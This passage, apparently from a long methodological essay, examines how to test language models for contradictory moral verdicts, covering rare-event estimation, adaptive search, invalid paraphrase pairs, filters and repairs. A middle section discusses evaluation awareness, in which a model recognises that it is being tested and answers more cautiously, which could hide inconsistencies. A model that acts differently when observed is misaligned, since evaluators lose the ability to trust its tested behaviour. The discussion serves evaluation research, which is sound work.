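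To apply the method to contradictions, one could replace the probability of a bad answer with the gap between two wordings. Suppose that one pair in 100 has a gap of at least 0.05, and one in 1,000 has a gap of at least 0.15. The negative natural logarithms of these gaps are 3.00 and 1.90, and the second is 0.63 times the first. Multiplying 1.90 by 0.63 again gives 1.20, which corresponds to a gap of 0.30, so one pair in 10,000 should have a gap of at least 0.30. Repeating the step gives a gap of at least 0.47 for one pair in 100,000.

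Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power, which is closer to a normative judgement but doesn't involve comparing paired answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether gaps between moral verdicts follow the same pattern. The forecasts also assume that test questions and users' questions come from the same distribution, so they don't solve the problem of the unknown $u(x)$.

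Asking a question once can miss answers that the model rarely gives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimated such probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples by drawing answers from a version of the model altered to comply more often, then reweighting the answers to correct for the change. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do without an altered model by taking more samples from partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome. Both methods use the model's internals.

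Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If rewording the locker story raised the chance of an unusual verdict from 0.001% to 0.1%, a search for 50-point gaps would miss the change, which is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But among a million users, the number who received that verdict would rise from about ten to about 1,000.

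### When a search finds nothing

An adaptive search that finds no violations doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, as a random sample with no violations would, because its cases aren't drawn at random from what users do. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss a real behaviour by varying the wrong part of the input or by stopping at a local optimum. It can also find examples too rare to occur in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that some searches over inputs find no trigger for the rarest behaviours, so the estimated probability of those behaviours is zero even though the true probability isn't.

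A test that finds no failures can be misleading. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a typical simulated humanoid robot fell about once in 110,000 random trials, so 10,000 random trials would have found no fall about 91% of the time. A program that learned from the falls of less-trained versions of the robot found a fall in a median of 33 trials. This worked because the finished robot failed in similar ways to its predecessors. If a new language model contradicts itself in ways that older models didn't, a search that relies on the older models' contradictions may miss the new ones.

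When a search program finds no weaknesses, testers can check how much that means by planting some and seeing whether the program finds them. *AdaT²* does this for customer-service agents by introducing faults in how they follow policy and counting how many each set of tests detects. For moral judgements, a tester could instruct a copy of the target model to condemn a locker search whenever the story says "her locker" instead of "the employee's locker". If the program finds only eight of twenty such planted weaknesses, its failure to find any in the original model is weak evidence that the model is consistent. Finding all twenty would be more reassuring, but the program may do worse on weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

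## Test cases that are invalid or unnatural

A search can report a flip that isn't a contradiction, because the two cases differ in a way that matters. Such a test case is invalid. A search can also find a real contradiction in an unnatural text, one that nobody would write. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) studied texts that programs had altered to fool a classifier. It calls an altered text valid if people find the same relevant meaning in it as in the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it.

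Suppose a program paraphrases the locker case as "After speaking to a colleague, a manager opens an employee's locker without asking." The paraphrase leaves out the report of a theft, which gave the manager a reason for suspicion, though the omission is easy to miss. A model that accepts the original search and condemns this one may be right both times, so the pair is invalid.

Now suppose the program moves the story to a biscuit factory on Mars and changes nothing else. The planet doesn't affect whether the manager should have asked, so the pair is valid, but no user will send it. Wording can also be unnatural, as in "Opened the manager, asking not, an employee's locker, theft being colleague-reported." A tester should exclude invalid pairs from the count of violations. Violations on valid but unnatural pairs are still violations, but probably few users will meet them, so the tester should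 count them separately.

### How a search collects invalid pairs

Suppose a search tests 10,000 pairs, and the program that checks equivalence has wrongly passed 2% of them. These 200 invalid pairs flip 90% of the time, because their facts really differ. The other 9,800 pairs flip 3% of the time. The search reports 180 invalid pairs and 294 valid ones, so the invalid share of the finds is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 38\%.$$

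The share of finds that are invalid grows as models improve. If valid pairs flip only 1% of the time, about 65% of the finds are invalid. Retesting on new answers removes flips due to chance, but an invalid pair will flip again.

An adaptive search makes the problem of invalid pairs worse because it builds new pairs from its earlier finds. Suppose variants of an invalid pair remain invalid and flip the target model's judgement 90% of the time, while variants of a valid find flip it 30% of the time. Invalid pairs then rise from 38% of the finds in the first round to 65% in the second and 85% in the third. The equivalence check helps little in the later rounds, because the surviving invalid pairs contain the kind of change it fails to detect. Terragni points out that a similarity score effectively becomes part of the test oracle, so its errors become errors in the verdict on the target model.

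An automatic equivalence checker can miss a change in meaning. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained for a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In one of their illustrations, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The pair has an automatic equivalence score of 0.65 out of 1, above the study's minimum of 0.08, but a classifier that changes its rating from positive to negative seems to be right. An optimiser that found this edit could insert "albeit terrible" into thousands of reviews and report a failure each time.

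Optimisers also drift towards unnatural text unless the tester sets a minimum for naturalness. They maximise disagreement, and a model's answers may be less settled for odd phrasing and strange settings because these are probably rare in its training data.

Recipes have these problems too, though less severely. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports a hand check in which the most common cause of false alarms was that the rewriting step had changed the text too much or too little. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Such errors still occurred when a language model did the rewriting.

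### What people found when they checked

Two reviewers checked 100 variants for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, and both judged that all 100 kept the core moral conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 94% passed every check and describe the remaining disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone or awkwardly placed sentences.

The results of the individual checks are less reassuring. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and they agreed on 75 of the 100. Together they flagged 26 different variants, but they both flagged only one of them. Two people flagging at random at the same rates would have overlapped on one or two. Either the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as an unintended change, or each overlooked most of what the other saw.

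The audit also can't rule out the error rate in the worked example. If 2% of all the variants had changed the core conflict, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13% of the time. And the reviewers sampled from all the variants rather than only from the flips, where invalid pairs would be concentrated.

The published examples of flips suggest that this matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give one example for each kind of change, all from dilemmas in which at least three of the four models changed their verdict. In the example where a background sentence is removed, the dispute is about body image and the deleted sentence gives the narrator's height, age and weight, which might affect the verdict. In the example for third-person narration, "my ex" becomes "their partner" in a quarrel over a gaming chair. This does no harm if the rest of the text still mentions the break-up,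 but otherwise it could affect who should keep the chair.

The paper acknowledges that its "content-preserving" rewrites can subtly change how responsible people seem, how prominent their intentions are, or how close the people involved are to each other. This applies especially to changes of viewpoint. "I opened her locker" and "the main person opened the employee's locker" describe the same act, but the first may sound more like a confession.

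Researchers who attacked simpler systems found much larger problems. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replaced words with synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. One used a genetic algorithm, and the other, TextFooler, used greedy search. Both were supposed to preserve meaning, but TextFooler turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). The genetic program scored 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. According to a grammar checker, 32% of the genetic program's texts and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals.

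They then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints. The new version required much closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and it rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. On five collections of texts, the share of cases in which the classifier was fooled fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The average rating for meaning, measured on three of the collections, rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18.

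Some of the lost successes may have been valid, since a threshold strict enough to exclude "motorbike" probably also excludes some good paraphrases. Most of the drop came from the limits on meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity limit, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

The study also shows how loose constraints can make a search method look better than it is. Earlier results had suggested that TextFooler's greedy search beat the genetic algorithm. When both used the same constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict set), but it needed about 4,400 queries on average, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

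Two later studies of altered texts had similar results. In *AEON* (2022), people rated 500 test cases that had reportedly exposed software errors. Their average ratings were 2.6 for consistency of meaning and 2.9 for naturalness, both below the scale's midpoint of 3. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 participants judged more than 3,000 original and altered texts. They recognised 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer and could often identify which word had been changed.

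Language models now write much more natural variants. In the study by Chen and Besenk, people judged 96% of texts fluent when a language model had weakened or removed an influential word, but only 22% when a program had inserted words at random positions. Fluent variants can still be invalid because their meaning has changed, and the change is harder to spot when the text is fluent.

### The dispute over outlandish cases

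A case can be well written and still describe something that would never happen. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are useful, and much of their debate also applies to testing.

The argument for unnatural test cases is that they isolate a single feature. In real workplaces, a manager who searches a locker after a credible report often also has a written policy, a witness and a history with the employee. If a model approves of the search, we can't tell which of these affected its judgement. An invented pair of cases can vary only the policy, even if no such workplace exists.

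*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests language models on this sort of case. Its trolleys head towards five lobsters, five sentient robots or the reader's best friend, and one rolls forever because of a construction error. Replacing people with lobsters is a crude but clear test of whether a model counts lives without regard to species. The paper also claims that morally absurd scenarios reflect the edge cases of real deployment better than the standard dilemmas. That could be true of strange requests in general, but testing the claim would require records of what users ask.

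Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, considers two objections to testing moral principles on outlandish cases. The first, which Elster rejects, is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so a case from another world can't refute them. The second is that people's intuitions about outlandish cases may be unreliable. For example, our sense of when a search is intrusive comes from ordinary offices and factories, and may be less reliable for a search on Mars.

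In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), Jonathan Dancy doubts that imaginary cases can settle what to think about actual ones. He is known for the view that a feature that counts against an act in one case can be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favour. If that is right, learning that ownership of the locker decides a stripped-down case tells us little about how much ownership matters in a full one, where the employee may have been promised privacy.

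Both objections are weaker against a consistency test than against a moral principle, because the tester isn't using the verdict on the Mars case as evidence of what is right. If a model approves of the search on Mars in one wording and condemns it in an equivalent wording, it has contradicted itself whether or not anyone has reliable intuitions about Mars. Dancy's point still limits what the tester can infer, since a changed verdict in a stripped-down case doesn't show that the same rewording would change the verdict in a realistic one.

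Unreliable intuitions still cause problems earlier, when somebody has to judge whether the two cases are equivalent. Outlandish stories also leave more for the reader to fill in. A reader of the ordinary locker case assumes that employment law, company rules and a police force exist. On Mars it isn't clear which of these exist, and two wordings may lead the model to fill the gaps differently. This can make it harder to establish that a pair is valid.

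The other main objection, which is specific to AI, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and respond differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier called a linear probe on the numbers inside each of six models. In every model, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that it affects their answers. The probe may also detect differences in style between the two sets of prompts. But if odd prompts look like tests, an optimiser that favours odd prompts will produce the cases a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

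A model that recognises it is being tested could distort a consistency test in either direction. If only the variant looks like a test, the model may answer it more cautiously than the seed, producing a real flip that the tester would wrongly attribute to the reworded detail. If both cases look like tests, the model may answer both cautiously, which would hide a contradiction that would appear in ordinary use.

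Researchers can look for remarks about testing in the model's answers, but these are hard to interpret. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts any explicit suggestion that a scenario seems artificial, even a hedged one. Such a remark about the Martian biscuit factory might just be an accurate description. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to scan transcripts for signs that the target suspected a test. Human reviewers found that all the positive results for models other than Claude were false or ambiguous. Scanning also misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

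Another approach is to disguise a familiar case so that it is harder to recognise, but this risks making the pair invalid. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gives models the classic trolley problem and a version about an airplane crash, which the paper treats as equivalent. The trolley problem and its usual answers may appear many times in a model's training data, while the airplane version is less likely to appear. If the verdicts differ, the model may have been repeating a familiar answer to the trolley problem. But the verdicts could also differ because crashing a plane raises moral questions that diverting a trolley doesn't.

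### What the filters cost

Testers have several ways of removing bad cases, and each also removes some good ones or leaves a particular kind of fault untouched.

| Filter | Cost | Good cases it can lose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | A model run in each direction | Paraphrases the checker misreads | Small changes of fact that alter the verdict |
| Fluency score | A model run for each text | Clumsy but realistic messages | Strange situations in good prose |
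| Edit limit | Almost nothing | Large rewrites, such as a new narrator | A single word that changes the facts |
| Human review | Minutes for each pair | Pairs that nobody has time to read | Changes that reviewers overlook |
| Real source texts | Collecting and screening them | Situations that nobody has posted | Errors made in rewriting |

An entailment check uses a language model to estimate whether one text follows from another. The paraphrase that drops the theft passes this check in one direction. If a colleague reported a theft to the manager, it follows that the manager acted after speaking to a colleague. The reverse doesn't follow, because the conversation could have been about anything. Chen and Besenk therefore check both directions and keep the lower probability:

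$$M(x, x') = \min\big(P(x \text{ entails } x'), \; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\big).$$

If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.10, the pair would score 0.10. That correctly marks it as suspicious, but it would still pass the study's minimum of 0.08. Chen and Besenk chose this minimum after seeing how many failures survived at each setting, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

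Their filters changed which method of generating test cases looked more effective. Deleting the most influential word from a film review changed one classifier's answer 17.57% of the time before filtering, but the rate of verified failures after the entailment and fluency checks was only 1.71%. When a language model weakened or removed the word instead, the rate was 7.10% before filtering and 2.54% after.

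The filters also change how useful targeting appears. Averaged over all the tasks and models, having a language model rewrite the word instead of deleting it raised the verified rate from 1.48% to 4.27%. Targeting the most influential word instead of a random one made less difference, raising the rate from 3.91% to 4.63% when the language model did the rewriting.

People then checked the filters' decisions. The entailment check accepted 189 of the sampled pairs, but people thought 10 of these had changed the correct answer. It also rejected 66 of the 245 pairs that people considered valid, or 27%. Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped, so these figures use the reading that matches the reported precision of 94.7%.

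Chen and Besenk regard the check as conservative, which it is by ordinary standards, but 10 of the 189 pairs (5.3%) were invalid. If that rate replaces the 2% in the earlier calculation, and valid pairs still flip 3% of the time, 63% of the finds are invalid. Precision that seems high among candidates can be far too low for a search, because the search picks out the invalid pairs.

A fluency score uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Chen and Besenk compared each variant's perplexity with the original's and rejected the variant if its perplexity was more than about 35% higher (a log ratio above 0.3). Comparing the two texts avoids penalising a Reddit post for slang it already contained, but the filter might still reject a tidy story rewritten as a hurried message, even though users do send such messages. The filter also caught only 29 of the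 95 texts that people judged not to be fluent.

Automatically making and checking a variant took an average of 4.71 seconds with a language model, compared with 0.22 seconds with the simple rules. At those rates, 10,000 variants would take about 13 hours on one machine with a language model, or 37 minutes with the rules.

Edit limits take fewer resources. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva capped changes to trivial details at 10% and an added irrelevant sentence at 20 tokens. Such limits keep a story close to its seed, but they still allow a one-word change from "without asking" to "without permission". They also rule out changing the narrator throughout the story, even though these models were most fragile to changes of viewpoint.

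Human review is the best protection against subtle changes of fact, but it is slow. If two people each spend two minutes on a pair, reviewing 10,000 candidates takes about 667 person-hours, while reviewing only the 474 finds in the worked example takes 32. Reviewing a random sample of 100 finds takes less than seven and would estimate the invalid share to within about ten percentage points. Reviewers should also see some pairs that didn't flip, mixed in without labels, so they don't assume every pair contains a violation or look for a difference that explains one.

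The question put to reviewers also matters. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how similar two texts are, because people may call texts similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. For moral cases, a better question might be whether any difference between the texts could justify a different verdict.

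Starting from real texts makes the situations more natural, but the program may still add unnatural wording. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) built 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia. They selected sections with headings such as "Criticism" or "Scandals", and Google's Gemma-3-27B model removed those that didn't describe a divisive issue. The same model then wrote two prompts from each remaining section, one for each side of the dispute, both beginning "Explain why". The issues are real and range from sweatshops in Bangladesh to the quality of remastered films. People annotated 200 pairs of answers to test the model that judged the answers, but this doesn't show whether users would write such prompts.

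Even when a pair of prompts is based on real source material, it may also be unclear whether the two answers have to agree. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops do more harm than good, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Gupta and colleagues count a model as inconsistent if it argues for both sides. On their scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 25 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68. A model that wrote both arguments about the locker search might hold contradictory views, or it might be doing what the user asked, as a debating coach would.

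### Reporting several levels of strictness

No single threshold suits every purpose, so a tester can report the violations that remain as the filters become stricter. The table below uses invented figures to extend the worked example back to the 12,000 pairs present before any filtering, of which 2,000 are invalid. As before, invalid pairs flip 90% of the time and valid ones 3%.

| Filter | Pairs left | Violations reported | Flip rate | Real violations | Share real |
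|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 2,100 | 17.5% | 300 | 14% |
| Loose entailment check | 10,000 | 474 | 4.7% | 294 | 62% |
| Strict entailment check | 7,050 | 255 | 3.6% | 210 | 82% |
| Strict check and fluency score | 5,020 | 168 | 3.3% | 150 | 89% |

A program can calculate the first three columns of numbers, but the last two require people to review a sample of the finds at each level. Anyone who wants to know whether the model contradicts itself at all can look at the bottom row, where most finds are real. A developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible would do better with the loose check followed by human review, which keeps up to 294 real violations instead of 150.

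In this example, the flip rate falls steeply at first as the filter gets stricter, then levels off near 3%, which suggests that some real violations remain. If it kept falling towards zero, invalid pairs might account for nearly all the finds. However, the example assumes that the valid pairs removed by a strict filter flip as often as those it keeps. In practice, the paraphrases that differ most from the seed may be the most likely both to flip and to fail the filter, so a falling rate can also mean that the filter is discarding real violations. A human review of rejected pairs that flipped would help to show whether the filter is removing invalid pairs or real violations.

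Testers should choose the levels before they see the results, or they may pick the ones that give the most striking number. They should also report naturalness separately from validity. In the table, adding the fluency score removes 60 of the real violations. These are still contradictions, like the other 150, and a developer may want to study them, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would encounter.

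## What a discovered inconsistency shows, and what fixing it achieves

Suppose a model condemns the search in 20% of its answers to one wording of the locker case and 80% of its answers to another. A tester has confirmed the gap on new answers and had people check that the facts match. Since only the wording differs, at least one of the model's two usual verdicts is unsupported, even if it happens to be right.

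The violation doesn't show which verdict is wrong. In chess, a player can sometimes find out by analysing the position further. Fluri and colleagues describe a position from a master-level game in which the engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. The move lets White force checkmate, so a player can see that recommending it was a mistake. In the locker case, there is no comparable way to check which verdict is wrong.

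Testing more wordings helps a little. If the model accepts the search in 18 of 20 wordings, the tester can look for what the two exceptions have in common. But the majority shows only the model's usual verdict, and one of the exceptions may be the wording that draws attention to the employee's privacy. A violation also doesn't show how many users will encounter the problem, since that depends on what they ask.

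### When either answer may be permissible

A pluralist would point out that in a true dilemma, a model that recommends opening the locker under one wording and leaving it closed under another may have given acceptable advice both times.

This is a good objection to tests that make the model choose an action, but it is weaker against tests that ask whether an act is wrong. If opening the locker is permissible, "the search was wrong" is false in every wording. If every option is wrong, as some philosophers think can happen, "the search was acceptable" is likewise false however the case is worded. A tester can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking about one act at a time and allowing the answer that either course would be acceptable. A model that firmly recommends opposite actions in two wordings, without mentioning that the choice is open, is at least overconfident.

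A tester can also state a moral policy in the prompt. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023) gives the example of Monica, who must decide whether to offer Aisha first authorship, the main credit for a piece of research. The policy in the prompt is that concern for others' wellbeing matters more than professional responsibilities. Under that policy Monica should make the offer, so answering that she shouldn't is inconsistent with it. A verdict and its negation can't both follow from the same policy and case. This reply works only if the policy settles the case. "Privacy matters" doesn't settle the locker case, though "privacy outweighs property" may.

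*Incoherent by Design?* uses broader standards. The researchers kept the scenario and the ethical stance fixed and varied only how they framed the question. They combined four scenarios with three stances (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics) and framed each combination in three ways, which gave 36 prompts. Three small open models answered all of them. Human annotators and Gemini-based agents translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is possible, permissible or obligatory. The researchers then compared each model's three answers to each combination in pairs.

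The emphasised contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from one scenario under one stance, where seven of nine pairs conflict. Across all the published results, 19 of 108 pairs conflict, or about 18%.

Even some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking where her dead husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. One framing describes lying to her as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and the other describes telling her the truth as neglect of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The model is asked in each case whether the act is right. Lying and telling the truth are different acts, so a model can approve of one and condemn the other without contradicting itself. Both framings also appeal to duties, and a duty-based stance doesn't determine which duty takes priority.

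In another published example, about dividing a library budget, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B called it "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" to fund the smaller branches. Under a different framing, it said that favouring the busy branches could also be justifiable. The two answers conflicted because the logical translation turned the first into an obligation to fund the smaller branches. If the model meant only that funding them was permissible, both answers can be true.

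The study doesn't answer the objection about true dilemmas, because its method can turn two permissions into a contradiction. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so some conflicts may be due to chance. A stronger test would state a policy that settles the case and ask about the same act in every framing.

### People contradict themselves too

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, so it may seem unfair to hold a language model to a standard of consistency that moral philosophers don't meet.

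But inconsistency is a fault in people too. If a personnel officer punished one manager and excused another because of the order of the sentences in their files, the first manager could fairly complain. Models can also be worse than people. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" on questions where human participants did not. And a single model may advise millions of people, which spreads any quirk it has. *Incoherent by Design?* cites an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice shifted users' judgements, and users underestimated the effect.

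The comparison with people does count against the same paper's more ambitious claim that a model must be coherent before anyone can align it with human values. People have values and act on them despite contradicting themselves. A model that contradicts itself on some close cases could still be reliably honest or kind.

*Consistency, Common Morality, and Reflective Equilibrium* considers the possibility that common morality is itself inconsistent. If so, an adequate ethical theory would sometimes have to contradict people's deepest moral convictions, and so would a perfectly consistent model.

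Pooling many people's views makes this worse, because pooled judgements can contradict each other even when every contributor is consistent, as with the three raters who disagreed about the locker search. Betz and Richardson (2022) use this to explain why language models are prone to inconsistency. They reduced the logical incoherence in a language model's beliefs by having it train itself, with a procedure inspired by a philosophical method called reflective equilibrium.

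### Comparing a suggestion with the model's second thoughts

John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium as a way for people to deal with their own unreliable judgements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with considered judgements, meaning those made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, and looks for general principles that might accommodate them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

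Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Oops, Did I Just Say That?*, turned a similar idea into an automatic test. A model makes a suggestion about a moral situation, criticises it, and reflects on the criticism. Let $s$ be the original suggestion and $g(s)$ the suggestion that the model makes after reflecting. The suggestion is a fixed point if

$$g(s) = s.$$

Suppose the model first advises the manager to open the locker because theft is serious. It then criticises this advice for ignoring the employee's privacy and advises the manager to ask first. The original advice was not a fixed point, so the test reports an inconsistency. The tester doesn't need to write a second version of the case or check that two versions are equivalent.

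In the 2023 preprint, Ma and colleagues counted 109,824 "unethical suggestions" from seven models. The later journal version, which names the method REEQ, covers 20,000 situations and eight models. On average, 81.22% of its test cases prompted inconsistent suggestions. REEQ treats inconsistency only as a proxy for unethical advice. This is more defensible than calling the suggestions unethical, because the fact that a model changed a suggestion doesn't show that the original was unethical. Only human raters can establish that, preferably by judging the original suggestions without knowing which ones the model revised.

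The request for criticism may also account for part of a rate as high as 81%. For example, one prompting method in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) asks a model whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, tells it in a second prompt to find mistakes in its answer, and asks in a third for a refined answer. The loop stops when the verdict and the model's confidence settle, or after three rounds. A model that follows instructions will probably find mistakes whether or not there are any. If a fixed-point test used such a prompt, some of the changes would result from the instruction to find mistakes rather than from unstable judgement.

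A tester could measure this by including suggestions that almost everyone accepts, such as returning a lost wallet to its owner. If the model revises these nearly as often as its other suggestions, the test provides little evidence about its moral views.

A suggestion can also survive reflection and still be bad. A model that considers only who owns the locker may criticise its advice, conclude that ownership settles the matter, and repeat the advice. Reflection may also have several fixed points. One wording might lead the model to settle on privacy and another on property, so that both suggestions pass the test despite a conflict that a paraphrase test would catch.

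REEQ reports a mitigation rate of 80.1%. The 2023 version made its repairs while the model was in use and needed access only to its answers. If the same check finds an inconsistency and tests whether the repair worked, a high rate shows that the model has reached an answer it will repeat. People would have to compare the answers from before and after the repair to show that the advice improved.

### From a violation to a repair

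A search may return a long story and a variant with many differences. Before trying to correct the model, it helps to reduce the pair to the smallest one that still produces the violation. The program undoes one change at a time and leaves it undone if the verdict still flips.

For example, in the invented ratings from the factorial design, the seed is written in the third person, uses the word "manager" and puts the theft report last. Its wrongness rating is 0.30. The search found a variant with all three features changed, which is rated 0.65.

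| Change undone | Rating | Still above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| "Supervisor" becomes "manager" | 0.60 | Yes, so leave it undone |
| Then, "I" becomes the third person | 0.30 | No, so restore "I" |
| Then, the theft report moves back to the end | 0.40 | No, so restore its position |

The reduced variant differs from the seed only in the narrator and the position of the report. Each step of the reduction needs new answers from the model, because otherwise a chance result could lead to discarding a change that matters.

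The program can then shorten the story by deleting the same sentence from both versions, but this can make a valid pair invalid. For example, if the story says that managers have no standing permission to open lockers and that the employee hadn't agreed to a search, "without asking" and "without permission" may be interchangeable. Once the program deletes those facts, the phrases can describe different situations, so someone has to check the pair again.

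Reduction also makes it easier to group violations. Five hundred violations may result from a handful of changes, such as a new narrator combined with an early theft report. To check whether two violations have the same cause, the tester can apply the change from one to the story from the other and see whether the verdict flips. The developer can then work from a list of faults instead of 500 separate cases.

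Correcting a fault is harder than finding it because the violation doesn't say which verdict to keep. A developer could train the model to give its more common verdict in both wordings, but this might entrench the worse one. Another option is to penalise only the gap between the two ratings,

$$|f(x) - f(x')|.$$

If the model rates the search as wrong 20% of the time in one wording and 80% in the other, the penalty disappears once the two rates match, whether at 20%, 50% or 80%. It also disappears if the model gives every act the same rating. The training therefore also needs pairs that should receive different ratings, such as a search with the employee's consent and one without it.

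Sometimes the fault lies in the principles that the developer gave the model. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares AI training to reflective equilibrium and describes red-teaming as a way to prompt adjustments to both judgements and principles. Developers use the failures it finds to train the model further and to revise how it should interpret its constitution, the written principles that guide it. If those principles mention both privacy and property but don't rank them, training on individual locker cases may only hide the gap.

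After the correction, the tester has to find out how far it reaches. If the developer trained the model on paraphrases of workplace searches, the retest could cover four combinations:

| | Workplace searches | Other moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase** | Did the correction work at all? | Does it extend to other subjects? |
| **Negation, option order and other relations** | Did it affect other relations in the same cases? | Is the model more consistent in general? |

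Even the test in the top left cell must use stories left out of training, since the model may otherwise have memorised the answers. The bottom row matters because developers hope for a model that is consistent in general but, as Fluri and colleagues point out, can test and train against only a finite number of consistency checks.

### One relation improves and another gets worse

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used their forecasting questions to test whether fixing one relation would help with others, with prompts as a simple stand-in for training. The prompt told the model to first write the opposite of the question, then answer both together. If this worked perfectly, the model would reason about the same pair of questions whichever one the tester asked.

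Another prompt, designed to fix paraphrase violations, told the model to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version instead. The table shows the share of strong violations, those above 0.2, for each prompt. The last column tests Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
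| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

In both models, the negation prompt reduced negation violations but increased paraphrase violations. The paraphrase prompt did not reduce paraphrase violations. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the models did not always arrive at the same standard form, and that the complicated instructions may have confused them.

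GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose only from 13 of 104 questions to 18, which may be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's rise of 11 questions makes chance a less likely explanation. Fluri and colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one check doesn't necessarily improve consistency in general.

It might not, because a prompt that makes the model's probabilities for a judgement and its negation sum to 1 doesn't stop them from changing with the wording. Suppose that in one wording of the locker case the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the search was permissible and 0.3 that it was impermissible, and in another wording it gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both pairs sum to 1, so the model passes the negation test, but its probability that the search was permissible still differs by 0.3 between the wordings. Nobody has shown that moral questions or present-day models would produce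 the same trade-off, so a developer would need to run the retest.

### Consistent but no wiser

A model could pass every consistency check while ignoring privacy altogether. Suppose it approves any search of a locker the company owns. It gives the same verdict however the tester words the story, orders the options or describes the employee, and it correctly reverses its answer when the question is negated.

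*Consistency Is Not Validity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, shows something similar in training. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, as formalised, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The small Gemma model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight answers each time, and the training rewarded the answers the model itself preferred. The reward was for argument quality, so any gain in consistency was a side effect.

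The table compares the original model with the trained one. The last column shows the original model with four chosen examples in its prompt and no extra training.

| Measure | Original | Trained | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
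| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

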